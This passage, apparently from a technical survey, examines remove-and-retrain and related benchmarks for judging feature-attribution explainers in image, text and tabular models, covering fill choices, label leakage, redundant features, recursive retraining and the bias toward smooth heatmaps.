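ROAD also changes which explainer ranks best. On CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, Integrated Gradients alone, and the squared and variance versions of Guided Backprop do best in the early part of the highest-first curve. Plain SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients had done worse than random pixels in the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues, though the data set and network were different. Blurred heatmaps also score better under ROAD, so factors other than leakage can distort its results.

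Researchers now use ROAD routinely. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) runs it in both orders from 10% to 90% removal on image transformers, alongside an older lowest-first test that fills removed pixels with the mean colour. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* applies ROAD to three ImageNet classifiers to limit leakage. The paper's new variant of Integrated Gradients got the best lowest-first scores on all three. Under highest-first removal, a competing method with edge-heavy heatmaps scored better on two, but only by 0.001 to 0.003, and the standard deviations over three random seeds were as large as 0.003.

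### The explainer's own baseline

Cai and colleagues object to changing the fill at all. Most explainers score features relative to a baseline, so if the test uses a different fill, its definition of removal doesn't match the explainer's.

Integrated Gradients with a black baseline may give a high attribution to a pixel in the middle of a white dog's fur, because turning that pixel from black to white raises the score for "dog". If the tester hides the pixel with Noisy Linear Imputation, it gets the average of its white neighbours and hardly changes. Integrated Gradients then loses credit for an attribution that was correct for its own baseline. Cai and colleagues avoid this by filling with the baseline of Integrated Gradients, but that favours Integrated Gradients over explainers without a baseline, such as the input gradient, and brings back a constant fill with all its leakage. Cai and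 colleagues also object that a generative model gives the tester less control over what changes in the image.

The choice of replacement, or fill, can matter more than the choice of explainer. Hama and colleagues computed the area under the deletion curve for the same heatmap of an albatross photograph with four fills, without retraining. The area, for which lower is better, was 0.270 with black, 0.366 with white, 0.663 with the mean and 0.981 with a blurred copy of the photograph. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher and Vielhaben, 2024) likewise reports that different fills, ranging from the mean to images completed by diffusion models, produce contradictory rankings of explainers.

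In medical images, a fill value that looks neutral can carry diagnostic meaning. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares three fills: the mean of the image, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of all healthy training images at the same position. The results differed, and the paper finds no clear criterion for choosing among them. The healthy average at least has a definite meaning, because a drop in confidence then measures the effect of making that part of the scan look normal.

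A tester comparing several explainers therefore has to accept that some of them define a missing feature differently than the test does. As a precaution, the tester can run more than one fill and report whether the ranking of the explainers changes. This takes little compute with ROAD but a lot with ROAR.

### Geometric Remove-and-Retrain

*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024; first presented at a workshop in 2023) treats an attribution as a direction in the space of all possible images. Instead of removing pixels, it moves each image a certain distance in the opposite direction.

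Their argument starts with two images from different classes that a network can tell apart as long as they differ noticeably in at least one pixel. ROAR lowers accuracy only after hiding every such pixel. Suppose the images differ by 1 in the first pixel, by 2 in the second and by a negligible amount in the third. An explainer with scores (1, 2, 0) matches these differences perfectly and one with scores (2, 1, 0) does not, but they tie under ROAR because accuracy falls after two removals in both cases. The result also depends on the coordinate system, since one removal would be enough in one where the images differ along a single axis.

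GOAR has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution v for every image x.
2. Subtract it, scaled to a chosen strength, to get x − v.
3. Add a little random noise and let a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, turn the result back into something that resembles the training data.
4. Retrain on the new images and count how many the network has misclassified at any strength so far.

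The last step uses a running total because shifting the classes too far makes them separable again. If one class is at −1 and the other at +1, moving each by 1 towards the other puts both at 0, where no network can separate them. Moving each by 2 swaps their positions, and a retrained network separates them perfectly again.

The third step is meant to prevent leakage. Subtracting an attribution leaves a faint pattern in the image, and a new network can learn to predict the class from it. Without the diffusion model, every explainer did worse than a random direction, and the gradients of the retrained networks showed grid-like patterns. Leakage can therefore arise from any alteration that depends on the class and leaves a trace, not just from constant fills.

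Park and colleagues tested GOAR on artificial data with 64 numbers per example, all centred on +1 in one class and on −1 in the other, with a variance of 0.3. They mixed increasing amounts of noise into the input gradient. GOAR separated good attributions from noisy ones, while ROAR and a retrained version of ROAD gave the same result for all of them. This is expected because any one of the 64 numbers is enough for about 97% accuracy. The result is also weak evidence against ROAR. All 64 numbers are equally important, so noise only shuffles features of equal rank, and a test of rankings should produce a tie. Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank them.

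Their comparison on tabular data is more damaging to ROAR. It uses the OpenXAI benchmark, in which the correct attribution comes from an interpretable model such as a logistic regression. They correlated each test's results with how well the explainers' top features matched the correct ones. The correlation was 0.97 for GOAR, −0.75 for ROAR and −0.48 for Eval-X on census data, and 0.95, −0.63 and −0.52 on credit data. ROAR thus tended to give higher scores to explainers whose top features matched the correct ones less well.

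The comparison favours GOAR, however. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the raw score is the list of coefficients, so the input gradient is correct by definition. Shifting the input in the direction of the coefficients also changes the prediction fastest. Integrated Gradients measures contributions to the output, and its values aren't meant as distances to move a pixel. On MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and three small tables, GOAR consistently ranked the input gradient and SmoothGrad highest, but this may be due as much to the test as to the quality of the explainers.

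Besides the retraining, the diffusion step takes three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10 on one graphics card. Park and colleagues say diffusion may fail to remove broad, smooth patterns.

### Text

Words have no equivalent of the grey used to cover pixels, and deleting a word shortens the text, whose length may itself be a clue to the label. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* therefore replaces each hidden word with a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a missing word. "The movie is great" keeps its length when "great" is masked. The paper also reports performance with every word masked, which is the lowest a perfect explainer could reach, because a model can still beat chance if one class is more common or if the task includes a second text that stays visible.

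The mask token is a constant fill that shows which words were removed. Noisy Linear Imputation has no equivalent for words, because a word can't be estimated by averaging its neighbours. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) deals with the distribution shift by fine-tuning a language model on partly masked texts before explaining it. The explained model has then been trained on mask tokens, so the tester can hide words without retraining, as in ROAD. A separate test checks at each step whether the masked text still resembles what the model has learned to handle.

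The choice of which words to keep can also reveal the label, whatever replaces the removed words. A film review may contain both "superb" and "dull". An explainer that keeps "superb" when the model predicts a good review and "dull" when it predicts a bad one reveals the prediction, even if the model used neither word. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built such explanations using only the model's predictions and the statistical association between words and labels. With ten words per review, they reached up to 83.7% accuracy on Eval-X, which is meant to prevent this kind of cheating.

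Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition of encoding in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which features were chosen adds information about the label beyond what the values of those features provide. They prove that neither ROAR nor Eval-X reliably ranks non-encoding explanations above encoding ones.

### Tables

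Table columns have no natural neighbours, so Noisy Linear Imputation and ROAD don't apply. Park and colleagues used Eval-X on tables instead, hiding each value with 50% probability while training the evaluator. Hiding the same columns in every row, as in *AGOP-IxG*, also avoids the leak.

In their regression experiments, Hama and colleagues hid different columns in different rows. They filled discrete columns with the most common value instead of the mean, which matters for a column such as electric charge, which is either +1 or −1 in the collision data. A retrained model could recognise every hidden charge if it were filled with the mean, which is close to zero, a charge that no electron has, whereas the most common value looks like any other entry.

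Filling a column with its most common value also removes less information. If 95% of houses have no swimming pool, filling that column with "no" changes only the other 5%, and the retrained model loses no information about the rest. In the house-price data, 36 of the 38 columns are binary, so many of the removals may have left the row unchanged.

Accuracy doesn't apply to regression, so Hama and colleagues measured the Huber loss. It grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few very expensive houses don't dominate the result. They also retrained with every feature removed. Such a model can only predict the same number for every row, and its loss is the endpoint of the curve for any ranking.

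## Redundant features and the gap between the explained and the retrained model

A correct explanation can score poorly on ROAR because the retrained model can use evidence that the explained model did not. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* gives the example of the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." Either "great" or "liked" is enough to show that the review is positive. If the explained model relies only on "great", a correct explanation gives "great" a high score and "liked" a score of zero. When ROAR masks "great", the new model learns to recognise positive reviews by words such as "liked", so accuracy does not drop and the explanation gets a poor score.

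The same thing happens when a tester removes one feature at a time. Covert, Lundberg and Lee point out in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) that if two perfectly correlated features both predict the label well, removing either one and retraining makes that feature look unimportant.

Trained networks tend to favour one of two equally predictive features. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) used images in which two properties, either shape and colour or shape and texture, each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was much easier than shape to read from the network's internal activations, and shape was easier than texture. Sometimes the less favoured property was harder to read than before training. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), the favoured property is typically the one that was easiest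 to read with a linear classifier before training. This evidence is indirect, because a network may represent a property without using it for its prediction.

### Model use, data content and what a new model can learn

ROAR's accuracy is often taken as an answer to the first question in this table, but it comes closest to answering the third.

| Question | Answer for the film review |
|---|---|
| What did the explained model use? | "great" |
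| What do the data contain? | Two clues, "great" and "liked" |
| What can a new model learn after "great" is masked? | To use "liked", if its architecture and training allow it |

The second and third answers differ when the information is there but a model can't extract it. For example, in one set of artificial reading exercises, an older type of language network answered 68% of the questions correctly and a newer one answered 100%, although both had the same texts.

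Covert and colleagues define the predictive power of a set of features S in two ways. The universal version describes the data:

v(S) = (lowest loss without any features) − (lowest loss of any model that has only the features in S).

The model-based version replaces the best possible model with the explained model f and averages its output over likely values of the missing features. Even this version doesn't isolate the features f used. If "liked" nearly always appears with "great", the presence of "liked" makes "great" likely, so "liked" gets credit even if f ignores it.

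Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with a linear model that predicts whether a person will die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). They explained its predictions with two kinds of Shapley values, which differ in how they fill in missing features. The interventional method ignores correlations with the known features and gave BMI exactly zero credit. The observational method estimates the missing features from the known ones and gave BMI some of the credit.

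Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between interventional and observational rankings depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model used. In their loan data, setting the top-ranked features to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default much more with the interventional ranking. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares more about the data than the model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the observational ranking found more of those 40 than the interventional ranking did.

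ROAR tends to favour observational attributions. Suppose every feature is either +1 or −1, x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and x₃ is an independent, weaker predictor of the label. The explained model computes 2x₁ + 0.5x₃ and ignores x₂.

| Explanation | Size of attribution for x₁, x₂, x₃ | Left after hiding the top two |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 2, 0, 0.5 | x₂, the copy of the stronger clue |
| Observational | 1, 1, 0.5 | x₃, the weaker clue |

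A retrained model does better with x₂ than with x₃, so the interventional explanation gets the worse ROAR score, even though it correctly shows that the explained model did not use x₂.

### The assumption that models relearn the same features

ROAR and DiffROAR assume that retrained models learn the same features as the original model. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* calls this assumption their main limitation, and redundant features can break it. For example, if colour and shape both predict the label, every network trained on the original images may favour colour, but a network trained on images without the colour can still learn shape.

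The same paper describes an extreme case in which all features are positive in one class and negative in the other. No feature is more informative than any other, so ROAR can't distinguish a good ranking from a bad one.

Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set has been removed, and they recommend testing several removal fractions to look for a sudden drop. They also suspect that many ImageNet pixels are redundant, because networks trained on a random tenth of the pixels still classified most images correctly. A sudden drop can reveal redundancy in the data, but it doesn't show which of the redundant features the explained model used.

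The problem has a simple solution for models that explicitly discard features. Hooker and colleagues advise masking the ignored inputs before retraining, so that the new model can't use them either. In the mortality example, the tester would blank out the BMI column from the start. Models trained with an L1 penalty, for example, discard features because the penalty grows with the total size of the weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. Linear regression with this penalty is called the Lasso, and Chen and colleagues note that it tends to pick only a few features from each correlated group.

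This works only if the tester knows which inputs the model ignores. A deep network rarely ignores an input completely, and it may rely on "great" in one review and "liked" in the next.

### Recursive ROAR

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* proposes Recursive ROAR, which computes a new explanation after each round of removal:

1. Train a model on the complete texts and compute an attribution for every token.
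2. Mask the top 10% of the tokens in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance on test texts masked in the same way.
4. Compute new attributions from the new model on the masked texts.
5. Mask the next 10% according to the new attributions, and keep the earlier masks in place.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until every token is masked, and compare the results with random masking.

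In the film review, the first round masks "great". If the second model relies on "liked", a faithful explainer will now rank "liked" highest, and the next round masks it. Ordinary ROAR would continue down the first model's ranking and might mask "movie" instead.

The researchers tested the method on the artificial data set with 16 features, four of them informative, and used the weights of a linear model as the explanation. Recursive ROAR gave exactly the same curve as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

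For example, suppose three of the informative features have signal strength 1, the fourth has 0.4, and the disturbance η enters all 16 features equally. The best linear rule gives each strong feature a weight of 0.79, the fourth 0.19 and each uninformative feature −0.21, because it uses the uninformative features to cancel η. Ranking by weight size therefore puts the fourth informative feature last. Under ordinary ROAR, a retrained model can still use this feature after the three strong ones are hidden, and accuracy stays at about 60% until 14 of the 16 features are hidden. Recursive ROAR recomputes the weights after hiding the three strong features, which gives the fourth 0.37 and each uninformative feature −0.03. It therefore hides the fourth next, and accuracy falls to 50% with a quarter of the features hidden.

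For summarising a curve in one number, the paper defines the relative area between curves (RACU). Let b(r) be the performance after masking a share r of the tokens at random, p(r) the performance after masking the same share according to the explainer, and b(1) the performance with everything masked. Then

RACU = area between b(r) and p(r) ÷ area between b(r) and b(1),

with straight lines joining the measured points. An invented example with five points:

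| Share masked | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, b | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Explainer, p | 90 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| b − p | 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| b − b(1) | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The first area is 0.25 × (7.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 + 2.5) = 7.5, and the second is 0.25 × (35 + 25 + 15 + 5) = 20. RACU is 7.5/20 = 37.5%. An explainer no better than random scores 0%, and one whose masking immediately reduced performance to the level of a fully masked text would score 100%. A negative score means that random masking reduced performance more overall than the explainer's masking did.

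### Results on eight text data sets

The study compared four explainers: the gradient, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients with 50 steps, and attention, the weights with which some networks combine information from different words. The researchers used an LSTM that reads a text word by word in both directions and has an attention layer, and RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that they fine-tuned for each task. They left out attention for RoBERTa because its many attention layers don't give a single score per word.

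SST and IMDB contain film reviews, Anemia and Diabetes contain medical records, and the task in SNLI is to decide how two sentences are logically related. The three bAbI sets contain artificial questions whose answers depend on one, two or three sentences of a passage. The table gives RACU in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Data set | LSTM: attention | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: Gradient times Input | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Gradient times Input | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
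|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
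| bAbI-3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 |

The Diabetes dataset gives the clearest evidence that redundancy matters in practice. Its records average over 2,000 tokens and contain many redundancies. The gradient did not measure as faithful for either model under ordinary ROAR, but it did under Recursive ROAR, with scores of 57.4% and 57.9%. The same was true of Gradient times Input for both models, and of Integrated Gradients for RoBERTa. Recomputing attributions therefore changed the conclusion on this dataset, although the early version of the ROAR paper had called it unnecessary for deep networks.

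No explainer was best in every case, and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* concludes that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scored −13.9% for the LSTM and 56.7% for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, it had the highest score on IMDB, SNLI and SST, while the gradient had the highest on the other five datasets. Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, and the researchers consider it rarely worth the extra computation. Cai and colleagues use Integrated Gradients as a standard for judging other tests, and these results are evidence against doing so. Attention was usually among the best explainers for the LSTM, although several earlier studies had found it unfaithful.

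RACU magnifies small differences when the task leaves little room for performance to fall. On SNLI, the LSTM scored 78% on the complete texts and 67% with the first sentence fully masked, because the second sentence stayed visible. The −13.9% for Integrated Gradients therefore corresponds to an average gap of at most 1.5 points. Some scores also have wide 95% intervals. On Anemia, Gradient times Input with RoBERTa scored 8.8%, with an interval from about −14% to 32%.

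Label leakage also affects the results, because the study explained the correct label instead of the predicted one. For example, if the tester masks "and" only in positive reviews, any remaining "and" marks a review as negative. Recursion can partly repair this, because the next model may rely on "and" to identify negative reviews, and the next round may then mask it there too. But RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly at 60% masking, so leakage may account for some of the −27.9% for Integrated Gradients.

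The step size also matters, because masking 10% of the tokens at a time can remove many unimportant words before the explainer can identify the redundant ones. With RoBERTa and the gradient on bAbI-3, masking 10% in one step, about 30 tokens, left performance at 65%. Masking only ten tokens, with retraining after each one, reduced it to 30%.

The researchers say their conclusions also hold for one-token steps. Faithfulness still depends on the task, but the best explainers change. With 10% steps, Integrated Gradients was the best of the four explainers for the LSTM on IMDB and the worst on all three bAbI sets. With one-token steps, it was the worst on IMDB and among the best on bAbI. The one-token runs stopped after ten tokens, so they cover only the start of the curve. Even so, a tester who reports a best explainer should also report the step size.

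### Whether recomputed explanations test the original one

Only the first round of Recursive ROAR uses the explanation of the original model. Each later round uses explanations of retrained models. The researchers acknowledge that the method evaluates an explainer for an architecture, not for a specific trained model. That is useful for choosing an explainer, but a hospital can't use it to check whether the heatmap from its own diabetes model is correct.

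Recursion can also hide an explainer's mistake. Suppose the model relies on "great" but the explainer marks "liked". The first round masks "liked", and the retrained model still uses "great". If the explainer now marks "great", the second round masks it, and both words are gone, just as they would be after two rounds with a correct explainer. An incorrect explanation can therefore pass Recursive ROAR, even though the recursion keeps redundancy from making a correct one fail.

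*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, by the same first author, keeps the recursion but drops the retraining, because its RoBERTa model has already learned to handle masked words. The researchers masked half of each batch during fine-tuning, at rates from 0% to 100%, and this did not reduce performance on unmasked text. They recomputed the attributions from this same model after each round of masking. The scores therefore describe this one model, and a redundant word counts only if the model can use it.

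The gradient scored 40.4% on SST and 96.3% on bAbI-2, compared with 26.1% and 57.8% under Recursive ROAR. Integrated Gradients rose even more on bAbI-2, from 42.0% to 98.3%, which erased the gradient's lead. The two sets of scores come from differently trained models, and only the Recursive ROAR scores involve retraining on texts that may leak the label, so the increases don't measure the effect of retraining alone. Later rounds also explain partly masked texts, not the text that a user would see.

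### Redundancy under KAR

KAR avoids the original problem because it keeps "great" instead of masking it. A new model can classify the review from that word alone, even though "liked" is gone. Cai and colleagues prefer KAR partly because a trained model need not use every relevant feature. They also propose freezing most of the explained model, which limits how much retraining can shift it to features it had ignored.

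But KAR gives the same high score to an explainer that marks only "liked", a word the explained model never used. It can also penalise a correct explanation. If the model instead averages the evidence from "great" and "liked", a correct explainer ranks both near the top. Keeping both words then fills two places with the same information, while an explainer that marked only one would have room for another clue.

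When two features are exact copies, a tester can't tell from retrained accuracy in ROAR or KAR which copy the explained model used, and recomputing the attributions doesn't help. The tester has to mask each copy separately in the explained model's input and see which one changes the prediction. This requires a model that can handle masked inputs.

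## How the shape of the removed region affects the score

Hiding one solid rectangle lowers retrained accuracy much more than hiding the same number of scattered pixels, even when both are placed at random. Junhwa Song, Keumgang Cha and Junghoon Seo measured the difference in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for an ICML 2026 workshop), using a ResNet-50 and CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives retrained accuracy in per cent.

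| Share of pixels hidden | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56 | 65.86 | 9.70 |
| 30% | 72.69 | 43.84 | 28.85 |
| 50% | 70.99 | 28.15 | 42.84 |
| 70% | 67.72 | 17.05 | 50.67 |
| 90% | 61.95 | 5.33 | 56.62 |

Removing a rectangle covering 10% of the image lowered the retrained model's accuracy more than removing scattered pixels covering 70% of it. Both masks are controls that use neither the explained model nor the class, so class information leaking through the mask can't be the cause.

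### Why blocks remove more information

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can often infer a hidden pixel from the ones around it. When 90% of the pixels are hidden at random, 57% of the hidden ones still touch a visible pixel, and 92% have one within two steps. If a single square hides 90% of a 224 by 224 pixel picture instead, at most 2% of the hidden pixels touch a visible one. The square is about 212 pixels wide, and the margins on opposite sides of it add up to only 12 pixels, so it almost certainly covers the object being classified.

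*JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (2026) measures this directly on 96 photographs, each divided into a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 47% hidden. A standard restoration method then filled the gaps as smoothly as the visible patches allowed. Its accuracy was 18.57 decibels for randomly scattered patches, 15.10 for four blocks and 13.56 for one block. The 5-decibel drop from scattered patches to one block is roughly a threefold increase in squared error. Part of the loss is detail that no visible patch touches, which made up 15.0% of the total for scattered patches and 29.5% for one block.

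Explainers also differ in how scattered their top-ranked pixels are. Integrated Gradients tends to mark small, scattered spots, while Grad-CAM marks broad patches. This gives Grad-CAM an advantage under ROAR that is unrelated to which method describes the model better.

### What blurring can and cannot add

Song, Cha and Seo isolate the effect of shape by blurring a heatmap before ranking its pixels. The blur uses only the heatmap, not the picture or the model, so the blurred heatmap can't contain more information about the model than the original.

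The formal version of this is the data processing inequality. Let X be the picture, A the original heatmap, Ã the processed one, and Z whatever the tester wants to learn about the model. If Ã is computed from A alone, perhaps with some independent randomness, then

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X).

Conditioning on X means that both heatmaps belong to the same picture. ROAR accuracy depends on how much information about the label remains in the altered pictures, so processing a heatmap can improve its ROAR score without adding information about the model. The 2026 abstract of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* concludes that a better ROAR ranking alone is not evidence of a more informative heatmap.

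The 2023 version made the stronger claim that pictures altered with the original heatmap always carry at least as much information about the model as pictures altered with the processed one. This doesn't follow, because ROAR uses only the mask, and the original mask may discard information that the processed mask retains. Suppose the heatmaps for two models are (5, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 4, 4), and the tester hides one pixel. The first pixel ranks highest in both, so the masks are identical. If the tester replaces each score with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours, the heatmaps become (2.5, 1.7, 0, 0) and (2.5, 3, 2.7, 4). The mask now hides the first pixel for one model and the fourth for the other, so it distinguishes them. The inequality guarantees only that the processed heatmap and its mask contain no more information than the full original heatmap.

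### A counterexample with two pixels

A small example from Song, Cha and Seo shows that the ROAR score can improve while all information about the model disappears. Each picture has two pixels, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is the value of the first pixel. The model alone determines which pixel ranks higher, and both rankings are equally likely. The tester hides the higher-ranked pixel by setting it to 0.

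| Altered picture | Probability | Best guess for the label | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| (0, 1) | 1/4 | either | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The best possible accuracy is ½ × ¾ + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 75%. This is also the average over the two kinds of model, since accuracy is 50% if the first pixel ranks higher and 100% if the second does.

If the tester processes every heatmap so that the first pixel always ranks higher, the processed heatmap is the same for both models and carries no information about them. The altered pictures contain only the second pixel, which is unrelated to the label. Accuracy therefore falls to 50%, which counts as an improvement under ROAR.

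The processing helped because it happened to favour the pixel that determines the label. If it had always favoured the second pixel, accuracy would have risen to 100%. The example proves that a score can improve for reasons unrelated to the model, but only experiments can show whether ordinary blurring does this on real images.

### Blurring real heatmaps

Song, Cha and Seo tested two filters on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CUB-200. The Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, with weights that fall off over a distance of about one pixel. The maximum filter, which they call max-pooling, replaces each score with the highest one in the surrounding 3-by-3-pixel square.

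Both filters move clusters up the ranking relative to isolated pixels. Suppose an isolated pixel scores 10 and everything around it scores 0, while elsewhere each pixel in a 3-by-3 square scores 3. Without a filter, the tester would hide the isolated pixel first. After the Gaussian filter, the isolated pixel scores about 1.6 and the middle of the square about 2.3, so the tester hides the middle of the square first.

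They hid 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels and averaged each result over five runs. They compared filtered and unfiltered versions of nine rankings on three data sets at each removal fraction, for a total of 81 comparisons. The table shows how many times filtering lowered accuracy, which counts as an improvement in both tests.

| Filter | ROAR | ROAD |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |
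| Maximum | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The comparisons are not independent, since the same heatmap appears at three removal fractions, but the direction is clear. The sign issue can't explain the result, because most of the rankings used squared attributions. The filters helped most on CUB-200. They had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps come from a late layer's coarse grid and are already so smooth that a filter this small hardly changes them.

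ROAD has the same bias even though its fill hides the mask better. It estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours, which works well for an isolated pixel. Inside a large hole, the neighbours are missing too, so the fill is a smooth blur.

Zhang and colleagues had come across the effect in 2021, when they ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 to test their own explainer, InputIBA. Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a smooth region that preserves the prediction, did slightly better than InputIBA. The team suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they blurred InputIBA's heatmaps, the difference disappeared.

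### Measuring smoothness by total variation

The total variation of a heatmap is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(a) = Σ |a(i+1, j) − a(i, j)| + Σ |a(i, j+1) − a(i, j)|.

The total variation of a mask of zeros and ones is the number of places where a hidden pixel borders a visible one. Hiding a random half of the pixels in a 224 by 224 picture gives a total variation of about 50,000, while hiding a central square of the same area gives about 630.

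Song, Cha and Seo plotted the retrained accuracy of each unfiltered ranking against its average total variation, with a separate plot for each data set and removal fraction. Smoother rankings, which have lower total variation, led to lower accuracy. In the 2023 version, a linear fit explained between 83% and 96% of the variance.

Each line is fitted to only about ten points, one per ranking. If a few very smooth rankings do well and the rest do badly, a line will fit closely whatever the cause. The filtering experiment is stronger evidence that smoothness itself matters, because it changes the smoothness of a heatmap while keeping the explainer and the model the same.

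### What this says about SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which clearly performed best in the original ROAR experiments, seemed to remove whole objects. Hooker and colleagues called this emergent behaviour and left to future research why it happens and why it helps. The results on random rectangles suggest that some of the benefit comes from the compact shape of the removed region.

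The smoothness also depends on how much noise the tester adds. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse how the model's output varies as a pixel's value changes. They split this variation into slow and fast oscillations, with frequency ω. Taking the gradient amplifies fast oscillations, and averaging over noisy copies suppresses them. For SmoothGrad-Squared with noise of standard deviation σ, the combined weight of a frequency is proportional to

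|ω|² exp(−8π²σ²|ω|²).

This weight is greatest at |ω| = 1/(2√2 πσ), or about 0.11/σ, so doubling the noise halves the frequency with the most weight. The heatmaps generally become smoother as σ increases, although the formula does not directly predict this because ω describes changes in a pixel's value, not patterns across the picture. A tester who selects the noise level with the best ROAR score may therefore just be selecting a smoother heatmap. Mehrpanah and colleagues also prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can give contradictory attributions at different noise levels.

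Shape probably doesn't account for the whole advantage. On Birdsnap, hiding the top 10% of pixels according to SmoothGrad-Squared with Guided Backprop left accuracy 21 points lower than hiding random pixels did. On CUB-200, hiding a random rectangle of the same size left it only 10 points lower. The two experiments used different photographs and training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SmoothGrad-Squared also identifies pixels in the right place. At 90% removal the comparison is useless, because a rectangle of that size covers the bird wherever it is placed. Small removal fractions are better for separating the effect of position from that of shape.

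### A correct heatmap may also be smooth

A preference for smooth heatmaps is harmless if smooth heatmaps are more accurate. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the fine speckle in gradient heatmaps is an artefact of the network's architecture. Many networks shrink their internal images by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group. The gradient flows back only to the position of that value, which creates a checkerboard pattern. The speckle also appeared in an untrained ResNet-50, so it isn't learned. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced it.

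Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the fine detail out of the gradient and used the result to predict how the output would respond to small changes in the input. The predictions were almost as accurate as with the full gradient, so the discarded detail had contained little information about the model's behaviour.

Their filter also improved most explainers on an inference-time test, the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. On a ResNet-50, the input gradient rose from 0.18 to 0.28, Integrated Gradients from 0.24 to 0.31 and SmoothGrad from 0.23 to 0.37. SmoothGrad-Squared stayed at 0.36 and VarGrad fell from 0.36 to 0.35, perhaps because they are already smooth. These gains are weaker evidence than the prediction test, because Muzellec and colleagues chose the strength of the filter to maximise this score, and a deletion curve may favour compact regions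 as ROAR does. The filter made almost no difference to another measure, the correlation between attributions and the effect of hiding random sets of pixels.

Blurring a heatmap can improve its ranking without violating the data processing inequality, which limits how much the heatmap can reveal about the model but doesn't require its ranking to be right. Suppose the correct scores for six pixels in a row are (4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0), and a noisy explainer gives (6, 1, 5, 2, 0, 1). Its top three are the first, third and fourth pixels, and the fourth is wrong. Averaging each score with its immediate neighbours gives (3.5, 4, 2.7, 2.3, 1, 0.5), which puts the correct three pixels on top. The averaging adds no information about the model, but it produces a better explanation. A better ROAR score after blurring could therefore reflect a more accurate ranking, a removed region whose shape does more damage,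 or both.

### Compact regions under KAR

Song, Cha and Seo did not test lowest-first removal. The same reasoning suggests that compact regions would often be a disadvantage there, because a small block contains less information about the scene than the same number of scattered pixels. At t = 0.9, KAR on a very smooth heatmap might keep a patch of 71 by 71 pixels. Little useful information remains if the patch misses the bird, but accuracy could be higher if it covers the head, because it preserves fine details of the beak and plumage that scattered pixels would break up.

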